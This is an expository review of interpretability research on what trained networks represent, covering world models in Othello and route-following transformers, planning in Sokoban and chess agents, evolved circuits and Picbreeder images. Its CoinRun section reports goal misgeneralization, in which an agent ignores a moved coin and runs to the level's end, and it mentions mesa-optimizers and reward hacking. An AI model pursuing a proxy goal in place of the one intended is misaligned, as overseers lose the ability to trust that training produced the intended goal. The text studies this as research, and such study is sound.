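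A second experiment tested whether a model gives each person a position in the whole family. In the original text, Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Changing the first sentence to say that Beth is Alice's mother makes Carol Alice's sister. The researchers copied the activity for the second relationship, including Carol's name, from the changed version into the original. If the models stored positions in the whole family, they would then have answered that Carol was Alice's sister. They mostly still answered that she was Alice's granddaughter, so they seem to store individual links and combine them when asked. There were exceptions, mostly in family trees, and the researchers do not know why.

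Separate links can also contradict each other. Qin and colleagues edited a few stored values in a model, which then named Beth as Alice's daughter but Daisy as Beth's mother, and no family tree fits both answers. An unedited model might not produce such contradictions, but correct answers to a few questions don't show that it has a single consistent map.

### A street map that doesn't fit together

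In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such contradictions in ordinary outputs. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Nearly all its next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection 91% of the time.

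A model's ability to produce legal next turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map. In one simple game, for example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, and the game continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations, using only the network's output probabilities. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each of its steps a probability above 1%. The tests use the same idea that defines the smallest finite-state machine. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, allow exactly the same continuations, and the compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations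 and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Its recall is the share of these that the network also accepts after only that route.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
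| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

For the last column, Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still reached the destination by a valid route. Without these detours, all three networks did so at least 96% of the time.

They also tried to draw a street map from the routes generated by the network trained on random walks. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. The network's mistakes are therefore not just random errors by a system with the correct map.

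However, the compression test is strict. Two routes to the same situation score zero as a pair if the network accepts even one continuation after only one of them, even if the continuation's probability is just above the 1% threshold after one route and just below it after the other. The network trained on random walks scored only 0.50 and its map has some errors, but it still found valid routes 97% of the time when random turns replaced half of its own.

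The networks trained on shortest routes failed more clearly. Their training data contained no wrong turns, so training did little to teach them how to recover from one. The location probe's results gave almost no indication of this weakness.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests and kept playing almost perfectly after random moves. The version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games failed both tests, and its play broke down as soon as random moves were introduced. It was trained on far fewer games, about 140,000 including some held out by the researchers, and expert players avoid most legal moves. Simpler measurements had already hinted at the difference, since its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the best probe misclassified about 9.4% of squares.

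### Orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

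They test the network by training it further on a small dataset whose answers depend only on the supposed state of the world, such as the positions, speeds and masses of the planets. If the network already organises its inputs by that state, it should give similar answers to new inputs when, and only when, their states are similar. Across 100 such datasets, the orbit network did this poorly.

The researchers also trained it to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. They got Newton's law every time from a model that received the true state.

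Part of this test may have been unfair. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but the network saw only positions, and a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. That could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why the formula left out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another obstacle in how the network's data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the network's embeddings had an $R^2$ of 0.86, which would make distances hard to calculate, although the embeddings might represent the coordinates more accurately in a non-linear form.

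Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on plain numerical coordinates in a simpler setting, with one planet and a fixed sun. They added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. When the network received 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

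The reason is that two positions are enough if the network knows the acceleration $a$. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$

where $a$ depends only on the current distance and direction from the sun. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, which is less sensitive to noise. The networks with long inputs did in fact predict better. Failing to find Newton's law was therefore not a failure to find structure, since Kepler's ellipses are also a good account of the orbits. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes without interventions, and both quantities were fairly easy to read in every network, so it is less certain which of them each network used.

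### What would reconcile the findings

The Othello results conflict most directly. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on a few examples. If a network organises games by the board, two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this measure, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708, so the earlier training had not improved the score.

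This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which showed that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves, because a network can use a representation for one task and rely on something else when it learns another. The researchers found that networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced still had the right legal moves.

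Most of the results fit the view that training preserves distinctions that help predict the training sequences. Many more distinctions help predict random games and random walks than expert games and shortest routes. This view would explain why a disc's owner matters more than its colour in Othello, and why an ellipse is enough to predict a planet's path. It doesn't explain why transformers and recurrent networks arrange the same grid differently, because that depends on the architecture.

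Researchers could test this view by combining the two kinds of experiment on one network. After training Othello-GPT on the random labels, they could change its internal record of the board and see whether its predicted label changes. If it doesn't, the network still has the record but doesn't use it for the new task. For the street networks, they could replace the activity for one intersection with the activity for another and check whether the next predicted turns become legal at the second intersection. That would show whether a network with an inconsistent map still uses the location that a probe can read.

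## Planning and goals in agents trained by reward

Unlike a network trained on lists of moves or routes, a network trained by reinforcement learning, usually called an agent, has no examples to copy. Training changes its weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The reward measures the outcome but doesn't specify how to choose an action. Agents can still develop elaborate methods of choosing, and several different goals may fit the rewards they received equally well.

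### More time before the first move

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Programs that play such games usually plan, using a model of the rules to work through sequences of future moves before choosing one.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a DRC that had neither a model of the rules nor a planning procedure. Its three recurrent layers each store a list of numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates these numbers three times before each action, combining each square's numbers with those of its neighbours. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty.

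Guez and colleagues defined planning by what an agent can do rather than by its mechanism. Among other abilities, they expected an agent that plans to make good use of extra time, so they made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Performance on harder levels rose by about 5%, although nothing on the board had changed. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

If an agent performs better after waiting, that is better evidence of planning than a high success rate, because a fixed set of reactions to the board would gain nothing from waiting. However, a network might need several updates just to carry information across the grid, without ever representing a future move.

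### A plan laid out on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and looked for the plan inside it. What happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares around it, and the network keeps separate numbers for each square, so they guessed that each square's numbers would hold the part of the plan that concerns that square. They looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".

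Linear probes predicted both variables far more accurately from the network's activity than from the board itself. A probe given only one square's 32 numbers did almost as well as one also given those of the eight surrounding squares. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The paths also changed as the network computed, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed a short but blocked route for a box, and then a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it did afterwards.

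To test whether the agent follows these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

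Guez and colleagues' inference from behaviour was therefore right, at least under Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate their consequences and act on them. Of these three requirements, evaluation has the weakest evidence, mainly examples in which the arrows changed for the better. Bush and colleagues guessed the form of the plan from the task and the architecture before they looked for it. The reward would not have helped them guess it, since it depends only on boxes, targets and the number of steps.

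### How the paths grow and compete

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the planning mechanism in another DRC network to its weights. Each layer keeps 32 numbers per square, which form 32 maps of the board called channels. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 represent future paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square.

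The network builds a path as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate a few squares next to boxes and targets.
2. At each update, other weights extend this activity by a square or so, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also spread these values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another path emerge.
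4. If two paths leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right. The network initially represented both paths with similar activity, and the slightly stronger representation eliminated the other within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both representations stayed active.

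Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%. Strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 by 10. Four more networks trained with different random seeds had the same path-extending weights and competition between paths, so chance affects this mechanism much less than it affects which algorithm some transformers learn for tracking rearrangements.

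The mechanism also shows that inferring a goal from behaviour can be misleading. The activity in this network's path channels does not reflect the length of a path, and the network favours short paths because they connect box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An observer would naturally infer that the agent compares path lengths, because it tends to take short routes and its reward subtracts 0.1 for every step.

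Whether the DRC searches depends partly on how search is defined. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) counted a process as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the one with the highest predicted value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. Bush and colleagues thought its planning strongly resembled a search that runs from both ends at once. The mechanism found later has features of both accounts, because unfinished paths compete, but their strength is not an estimate of the total reward.

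The 2025 paper nevertheless presents the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network reasons, but it is less clear that it has a goal, because its preference for short routes comes from how fast activity spreads rather than from anything that represents the preference.

### Future moves in a chess network

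Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with an explicit search through future positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It is a 15-layer transformer that receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move, with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Unlike the Sokoban agents, it learned from the results of searches that used an earlier network, though its training data did not include the steps of those searches.

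The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activity for one square with the activity it would have in a slightly altered position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square altered in the position and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

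They then found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a copy with random weights.

These results concern one line of play in difficult positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line, but that this varies greatly between positions.

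Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity after each layer into move probabilities. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The tests Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

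Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly. When they changed the activity near the end of the network so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training objective did not favour the mistakes. When the researchers ran these puzzles through the search that generates the training data, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. An observer who saw only the network's wrong answers might conclude that it can't find the winning line. Llama-3.1-8B likewise computes the correct sum in many cases where it gives a wrong answer about months.

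### Learning after training has stopped

Training by reward can also produce a network that learns by a method of its own. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many related tasks, and the networks could then learn new tasks of the same kind while their weights stayed fixed. The training algorithm had shaped a second learning algorithm, which ran in the network's activity and could differ from the first. (Evolution can produce learning rules too, as the next section describes.)

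*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Each machine pays out with a probability that is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and stays the same for the whole episode. The agent's weights change over many episodes of training but are fixed within each one. The agent still adapts its choices within an episode to the payouts it receives, and its activity settles into different patterns for different payout probabilities.

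Someone who knows how the machines are set up can work out what an ideal learner would track. Its estimate of a machine's payout probability after $n$ tries and $k$ wins would be

$\dfrac{k+1}{n+2}$

Three wins in four tries give an estimated chance of winning of 0.67, while an untried machine starts at 0.5. The wins and tries on each of the two machines are all the agent needs from the past, so researchers could look for these four numbers in the network, much as Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs about a hidden source. But the agent also needs a rule for when to try the machine it knows less about, and the estimates alone don't determine this rule.

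Later studies have found such learning in other networks, including transformers that learn from examples in their input, but Jenner and colleagues note that many of these studies test behaviour rather than mechanism. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) did look inside a recurrent network, which had been trained by reward on a different task, making choices that depended on context. The network's units had formed groups that excite their own members and inhibit other groups, although nobody had specified this arrangement.

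### The coin at the end of the level

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

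Nothing in training could have revealed this. The agent was given a reward of 1 for touching the coin. As long as the coin stands at the end of the level, a reward of 1 for reaching the end would be the same for everything the agent might do, and would change its weights in the same way. A perfect score on a million more such levels, or even a complete record of training, would therefore not show which of the two the agent will pursue when the coin is somewhere else. Only inductive bias can favour one over the other. The reward had no flaw for the agent to exploit, unlike in the cases of reward hacking in a later section.

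Moving the coin distinguishes the two goals, but only if the observer measures more than how often the agent gets the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because many coins lay in its path, the paper's baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent ran on past coins that it missed.

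Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place, and the more often it was, the less often the agents ran past it. Moving the coin a short distance can be enough, because an agent that runs past it still loses reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it then collected coins anywhere in the level.

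The experiment rules out that the original agent seeks the coin wherever the coin is, but what the agent had learned instead is less certain. Its behaviour fits both "reach the end" and "keep moving right", and a level with its end on the left would distinguish these. The agent might also have no internal state that represents a goal, only a set of reactions that carry it to the right.

### Different rewards with the same best behaviour

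Different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in every possible test. Suppose an agent can be in state A or B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other state. The reward $R$ is 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with a reward $n$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma = 0.9$. It should therefore move to B and stay there.

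Now give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$ and define a new reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$:

$R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$

With $\Phi(A) = 10$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$, the rewards look very different. The totals in the table are for an agent that acts optimally after the step shown.

| Step | $R$ | $R'$ | Total under $R$ | Total under $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
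| Move from A to B | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Move from B to A | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

$R'$ charges 10 for moving to B and pays 10 for leaving it, so it looks like a reward for being in A. Yet the best behaviour is still to move to B and stay. The payment for leaving is a kind of loan, because the agent has to pay to return. For any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the added terms cancel:

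$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = -\Phi(s_0)$

The change to the total therefore depends only on where the agent starts. Every option in A loses 10 and every option in B loses nothing, so the order of the options within each stays the same. The cancellation also doesn't depend on which moves are possible, so redesigning the environment would not help an observer distinguish $R$ from $R'$, although moving the coin in CoinRun did help observers tell possible goals apart.

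Assuming that the reward depends only on the state in which a step begins rules out $R'$, which gives −1 for one step from A and −10 for the other. In this example, the only rewards left are $R$ and versions of it with a different scale or a constant added.

The ambiguity matters little for an agent that maximises the discounted total, since both rewards predict the same actions. But it does matter for an agent that considers only the next reward. Given $R'$, such an agent would stay in A, or move there at once if it started in B.

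### Telling goals from mistakes

An observer usually doesn't know how well an agent pursues its goals. Suppose an agent always goes to A and stays there. At least four explanations fit:

| How the agent chooses | What it is rewarded for |
|---|---|
| It maximises the discounted total | Being in A |
| It considers only the next reward | $R'$ |
| It always takes the step with the lower total | Being in B |
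| It follows the rule "go to A and stay" | Nothing |

Which explanation is correct matters if someone wants to help the agent. Under the third explanation, the agent's goal is to be in B and it fails every time, so helping it would mean taking it to B.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't infer an agent's goals by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. An explanation in which the agent seeks lower reward is about as simple as one in which it seeks higher reward, since only that word and the reward itself change. A rule that specifies the agent's actions without any goal is simpler still. A true account of a person would have to describe many particular biases, so it would probably be more complicated than these false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer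 has to assume something about how goals relate to actions, and can't learn it from behaviour.

The usual assumption is that the agent mostly chooses well and makes random slips. This excludes the perverse explanation, but it treats any systematic error as a preference. For the chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong, it would suggest that the network prefers quiet positions to winning. But the network also estimates the chance of winning from any position, and in 97.0% of those puzzles its estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. An observer can also study an agent on tasks where its goal is known, learn its typical errors, and assume it makes the same errors elsewhere.

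Observers can also look inside an artificial agent. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. From outside, this could be a mistake or a preference for walking. During these circles, the plan's accuracy, measured with a probe, rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other levels. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained versions of the network that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more standing still replaced walking in circles. Most of the circles therefore give the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

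## Evolved circuits, learning rules and image networks

Evolutionary search specifies less about a system's internals than gradient training does. It starts with a population of random candidates, each with a genome, usually a string of bits. A computer scores each candidate's performance, called its fitness, and copies the fitter candidates more often into the next generation. It varies the copies by flipping a few bits (mutation) and swapping stretches of genome between pairs (crossover), then repeats the process, often for thousands of generations.

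Gradient descent needs a system made of adjustable numbers. Evolutionary search only compares the scores of whole candidates, so it can also work on wiring diagrams, learning rules and physical devices. The designer still decides what the genome can describe, and this choice can determine much of the result.

### Selecting for the ability to learn

The philosopher David Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used evolutionary search to find rules for training a network. His networks had a single layer, with two to seven inputs and one output. The genome contained no weights, only a formula for changing them:

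$\Delta w = k_0(k_1w + k_2a + k_3o + k_4t + k_5wa + k_6wo + k_7wt + k_8ao + k_9at + k_{10}ot)$

Here $w$ is the current weight, $a$ the activity of the input it comes from, $o$ the network's output and $t$ the correct output. Five bits encoded $k_0$, which could be 0 or a power of two from 1/256 to 64, with either sign. Three bits encoded each of the other ten numbers, which could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4, so a genome had 35 bits.

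Chalmers wrote 30 tasks that such networks can learn, such as detecting whether the fifth input was on or recognising a single pattern. To score a formula on a task, he gave a network random weights, let the formula change them during ten passes through the examples, and measured the remaining error. A score of 50% meant chance and 100% meant perfect learning. A formula's fitness was its average score on 20 tasks. Each run evolved a population of 40 formulas for 1,000 generations.

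All the random formulas at the start scored between 40% and 60%. The best formulas at the end of ten runs were much better:

| Result | Number of runs | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 2 | 89.6%, 98.0% |
| Delta rule with a constant subtracted from $a$ | 2 | 97.6%, 98.3% |
| One other formula, the same each time | 3 | 92.9%, 93.2%, 94.3% |
| Various other formulas | 3 | 79.2%, 89.8%, 89.8% |

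The delta rule is a standard method that engineers already used:

$\Delta w = \eta\, a\,(t - o)$

The delta rule raises the weights from active inputs if the output is too low and lowers them if it is too high. The two runs that found it differed only in the step size $\eta$. The search used no gradients, but the rule it found is a form of gradient descent for a network with one layer.

Nobody had put the delta rule in, but Chalmers had knowingly chosen a formula that could express it, and he acknowledged that critics might object to this. That choice doesn't fully explain the result. Only about one genome in 1.5 million encodes the delta rule, so 40,000 random genomes, the most a run could test, would include it about 3% of the time. Chalmers found it in perhaps 20% of runs.

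An observer could not have determined from the fitness score which rule had evolved. One of the variants scored about the same as the delta rule, but it replaces $a$ with $a - 0.5$, so it also changes the weights from inactive inputs, in the opposite direction.

The variety of tasks mattered more. When Chalmers selected formulas on a single task, they averaged 89.7% on that task but 53% on new ones. With 20 tasks, they averaged 92.3% on those tasks and 91.9% on new ones, and about ten tasks were enough to bring the two scores close together. A score of around 90% on the tasks used for selection could therefore come from either a general learning method or one that worked only for a single task.

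### Learning without a place for the memory

*The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (Baxter 2025, first published in 1992) describes a similar search in an area with no known solutions. All unit activities and connection weights in the networks are either +1 or −1. Some weights are fixed, and the rest are learnable. At every step, a rule sets each learnable weight based only on the activities of the two units it connects. There are 16 such rules, and the genome specifies one of them together with the network's wiring.

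The networks had to learn any of the four functions from one binary input to one binary output. During training, Baxter held the input and output at the correct values and let everything else change. Afterwards he set only the input and checked the output. Four of five runs produced a network that learned perfectly under all the conditions he tested. All five runs produced Hebb's rule, which sets a weight to +1 if its two units have the same activity and −1 if their activities differ.

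This rule alone doesn't explain how a network stores what it has learned. The network Baxter analysed has two learnable weights, so one might guess that each stores the answer to one input. The table shows the weights the network settles into once it has learned a function.

| Function learned | Weights when the input is +1 | Weights when the input is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
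| Reverse the input | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Always +1 | +1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Always −1 | −1, +1 | +1, +1 |

The weights −1, +1 can accompany either "always +1" or "always −1", depending on the input. The two cases differ in their hidden units, which are all at +1 for the first function and all at −1 for the second. Baxter concluded that the ability to learn belongs to the whole network and that no part of it is dedicated to a single answer. An investigator who read only the learnable weights could not always tell what the network had learned.

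### The chip that told two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) applied evolutionary search to a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of cells that a computer can rewire. Each cell computes a simple logical function of signals from its neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and a genome of 1,800 bits set the cells' functions and connections.

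The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This is hard without a clock or outside components, because a cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Fitness depended on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The computer loaded every genome onto the chip and measured the output, so selection acted on the chip's physical behaviour rather than on a simulation of its logic. After about 4,100 generations of 50 circuits, the best circuit made no visible errors.

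Thompson traced the wires and removed everything from the diagram that had no path to the output, which left about half of the cells and connections. He then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no path to the output, so judging by the diagram, they could not matter. Yet fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used the signal it computed.

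These cells must have affected the others by some route besides the normal wires. Thompson suggested the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. A logic gate is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, though engineers usually treat it as either on or off. Selection was not limited to circuits that fit this simplification.

The circuit also depended on the particular silicon and its temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that occurred during evolution, but made occasional errors when the chip was hotter or colder. Thompson also loaded the same genome onto a different part of the same chip, which kept the logic identical but used different physical components, and the circuit's fitness fell by about 7%.

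This problem affects neural networks in ordinary software less, since their weights and code determine their output, apart from small rounding differences. But in Thompson's search for the necessary cells, fixing some cells individually had effects too small for his automatic test to detect, while fixing them all together had a noticeable effect. Experiments on neural networks that change one component at a time can likewise miss components that matter together.

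### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced a new set by mutating and combining the networks that drew them. There was no target picture. Each network took the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returned a colour. The search started with small networks and occasionally added units and connections.

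In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues converted a skull-drawing Picbreeder network to standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The two pictures look identical, and since each shows its network's output for every point, the networks give practically the same outputs on all their inputs.

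The researchers could also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows irregular patches, with no clear symmetry before the output. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

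A small example shows what it means to unify a regularity. Both of these functions equal $|x|$ when all their weights are 1:

$k\,[\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)]$

$a\max(0, x) + b\max(0, -x)$

Changing $k$ changes the slope on both sides, so the result stays symmetric. The second function has no such weight, because $a$ affects only the right side and $b$ only the left. The two functions give the same outputs until someone changes a weight.

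Kumar and colleagues ran what they call weight sweeps on the skull networks, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. Varying some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. They published all the sweeps, so readers don't have to rely on the selected examples.

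The difference between the networks remained when the researchers used a statistical method to look for better combinations of units, and when they changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on how one divides up the activity. They ran these tests because the trained network could also be orderly, but in combinations of units that single-unit pictures don't show. A rotated hidden layer, as in the earlier linear networks, would have this effect.

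The difference may come more from what the users selected than from evolution itself. At every step they saw what mutations did to a picture. If most mutations turned it into noise, they had little to choose from, so their choices favoured networks whose weights had coherent effects. Gradient descent used only the colour errors for one finished picture. An earlier study by Woolley and Stanley supports this explanation. They used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing, and the resulting networks were much larger than the originals.

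### What happens when the networks learn more

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the difference shows in the networks' outputs after retraining. They retrained each network on only part of its picture, for example to open the skull's mouth in small steps and close it again. After 30 rounds, the rest of the picture was largely intact in the evolved networks but had deteriorated much more in the networks trained by gradient descent. An observer who can retrain a network but not look inside it may therefore be able to distinguish two networks with identical outputs.

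The researchers had created the open mouth by varying one of the evolved network's weights, which might have given that network an advantage. So they repeated the test with an open mouth and a smaller nose drawn by an image-editing model. The evolved network still forgot less, although some edited pictures worked better than others. When they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a great deal.

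The test mainly detects entanglement. A network that computed $|x|$ with separate weights, $a$ for positive numbers and $b$ for negative ones, would be fractured but would still pass, because retraining on positive numbers would leave $b$ unchanged.

### From a skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it may limit their ability to generalise, create and continue learning, especially on subjects with little training data. They also suggest that better performance in larger models might hide the problem. They present this as a hypothesis and say they are not claiming that all gradient training must produce fractured representations.

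Some of their evidence comes from outputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly counted nine things when given 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but ten when given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for the two sums. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

Such errors are weak evidence of separate procedures, since a single shared procedure could also fail if the model misread one of the questions. Correct answers are no more informative. GPT-4 answered the question about birds correctly, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it might have developed one shared procedure for arithmetic or merely learned to cover more cases.

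They also cite evidence from model internals, including the arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found and the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a mechanism can consist of many rules and still be unified in their sense, if the model reuses it wherever it applies. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both reuse parts of their addition mechanisms outside plain sums, whereas a model without a unified mechanism might have one method for counting pencils and another for counting chickens.

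The skull is also an unusual training task. The network was trained on every point of one picture, so it had no unseen points to predict, and treating the two sides separately could give the same error as treating them symmetrically. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would lead a network to represent symmetry once. Gradient descent does produce orderly representations for some other data. Transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five independent sources represented beliefs about each source in largely separate dimensions.

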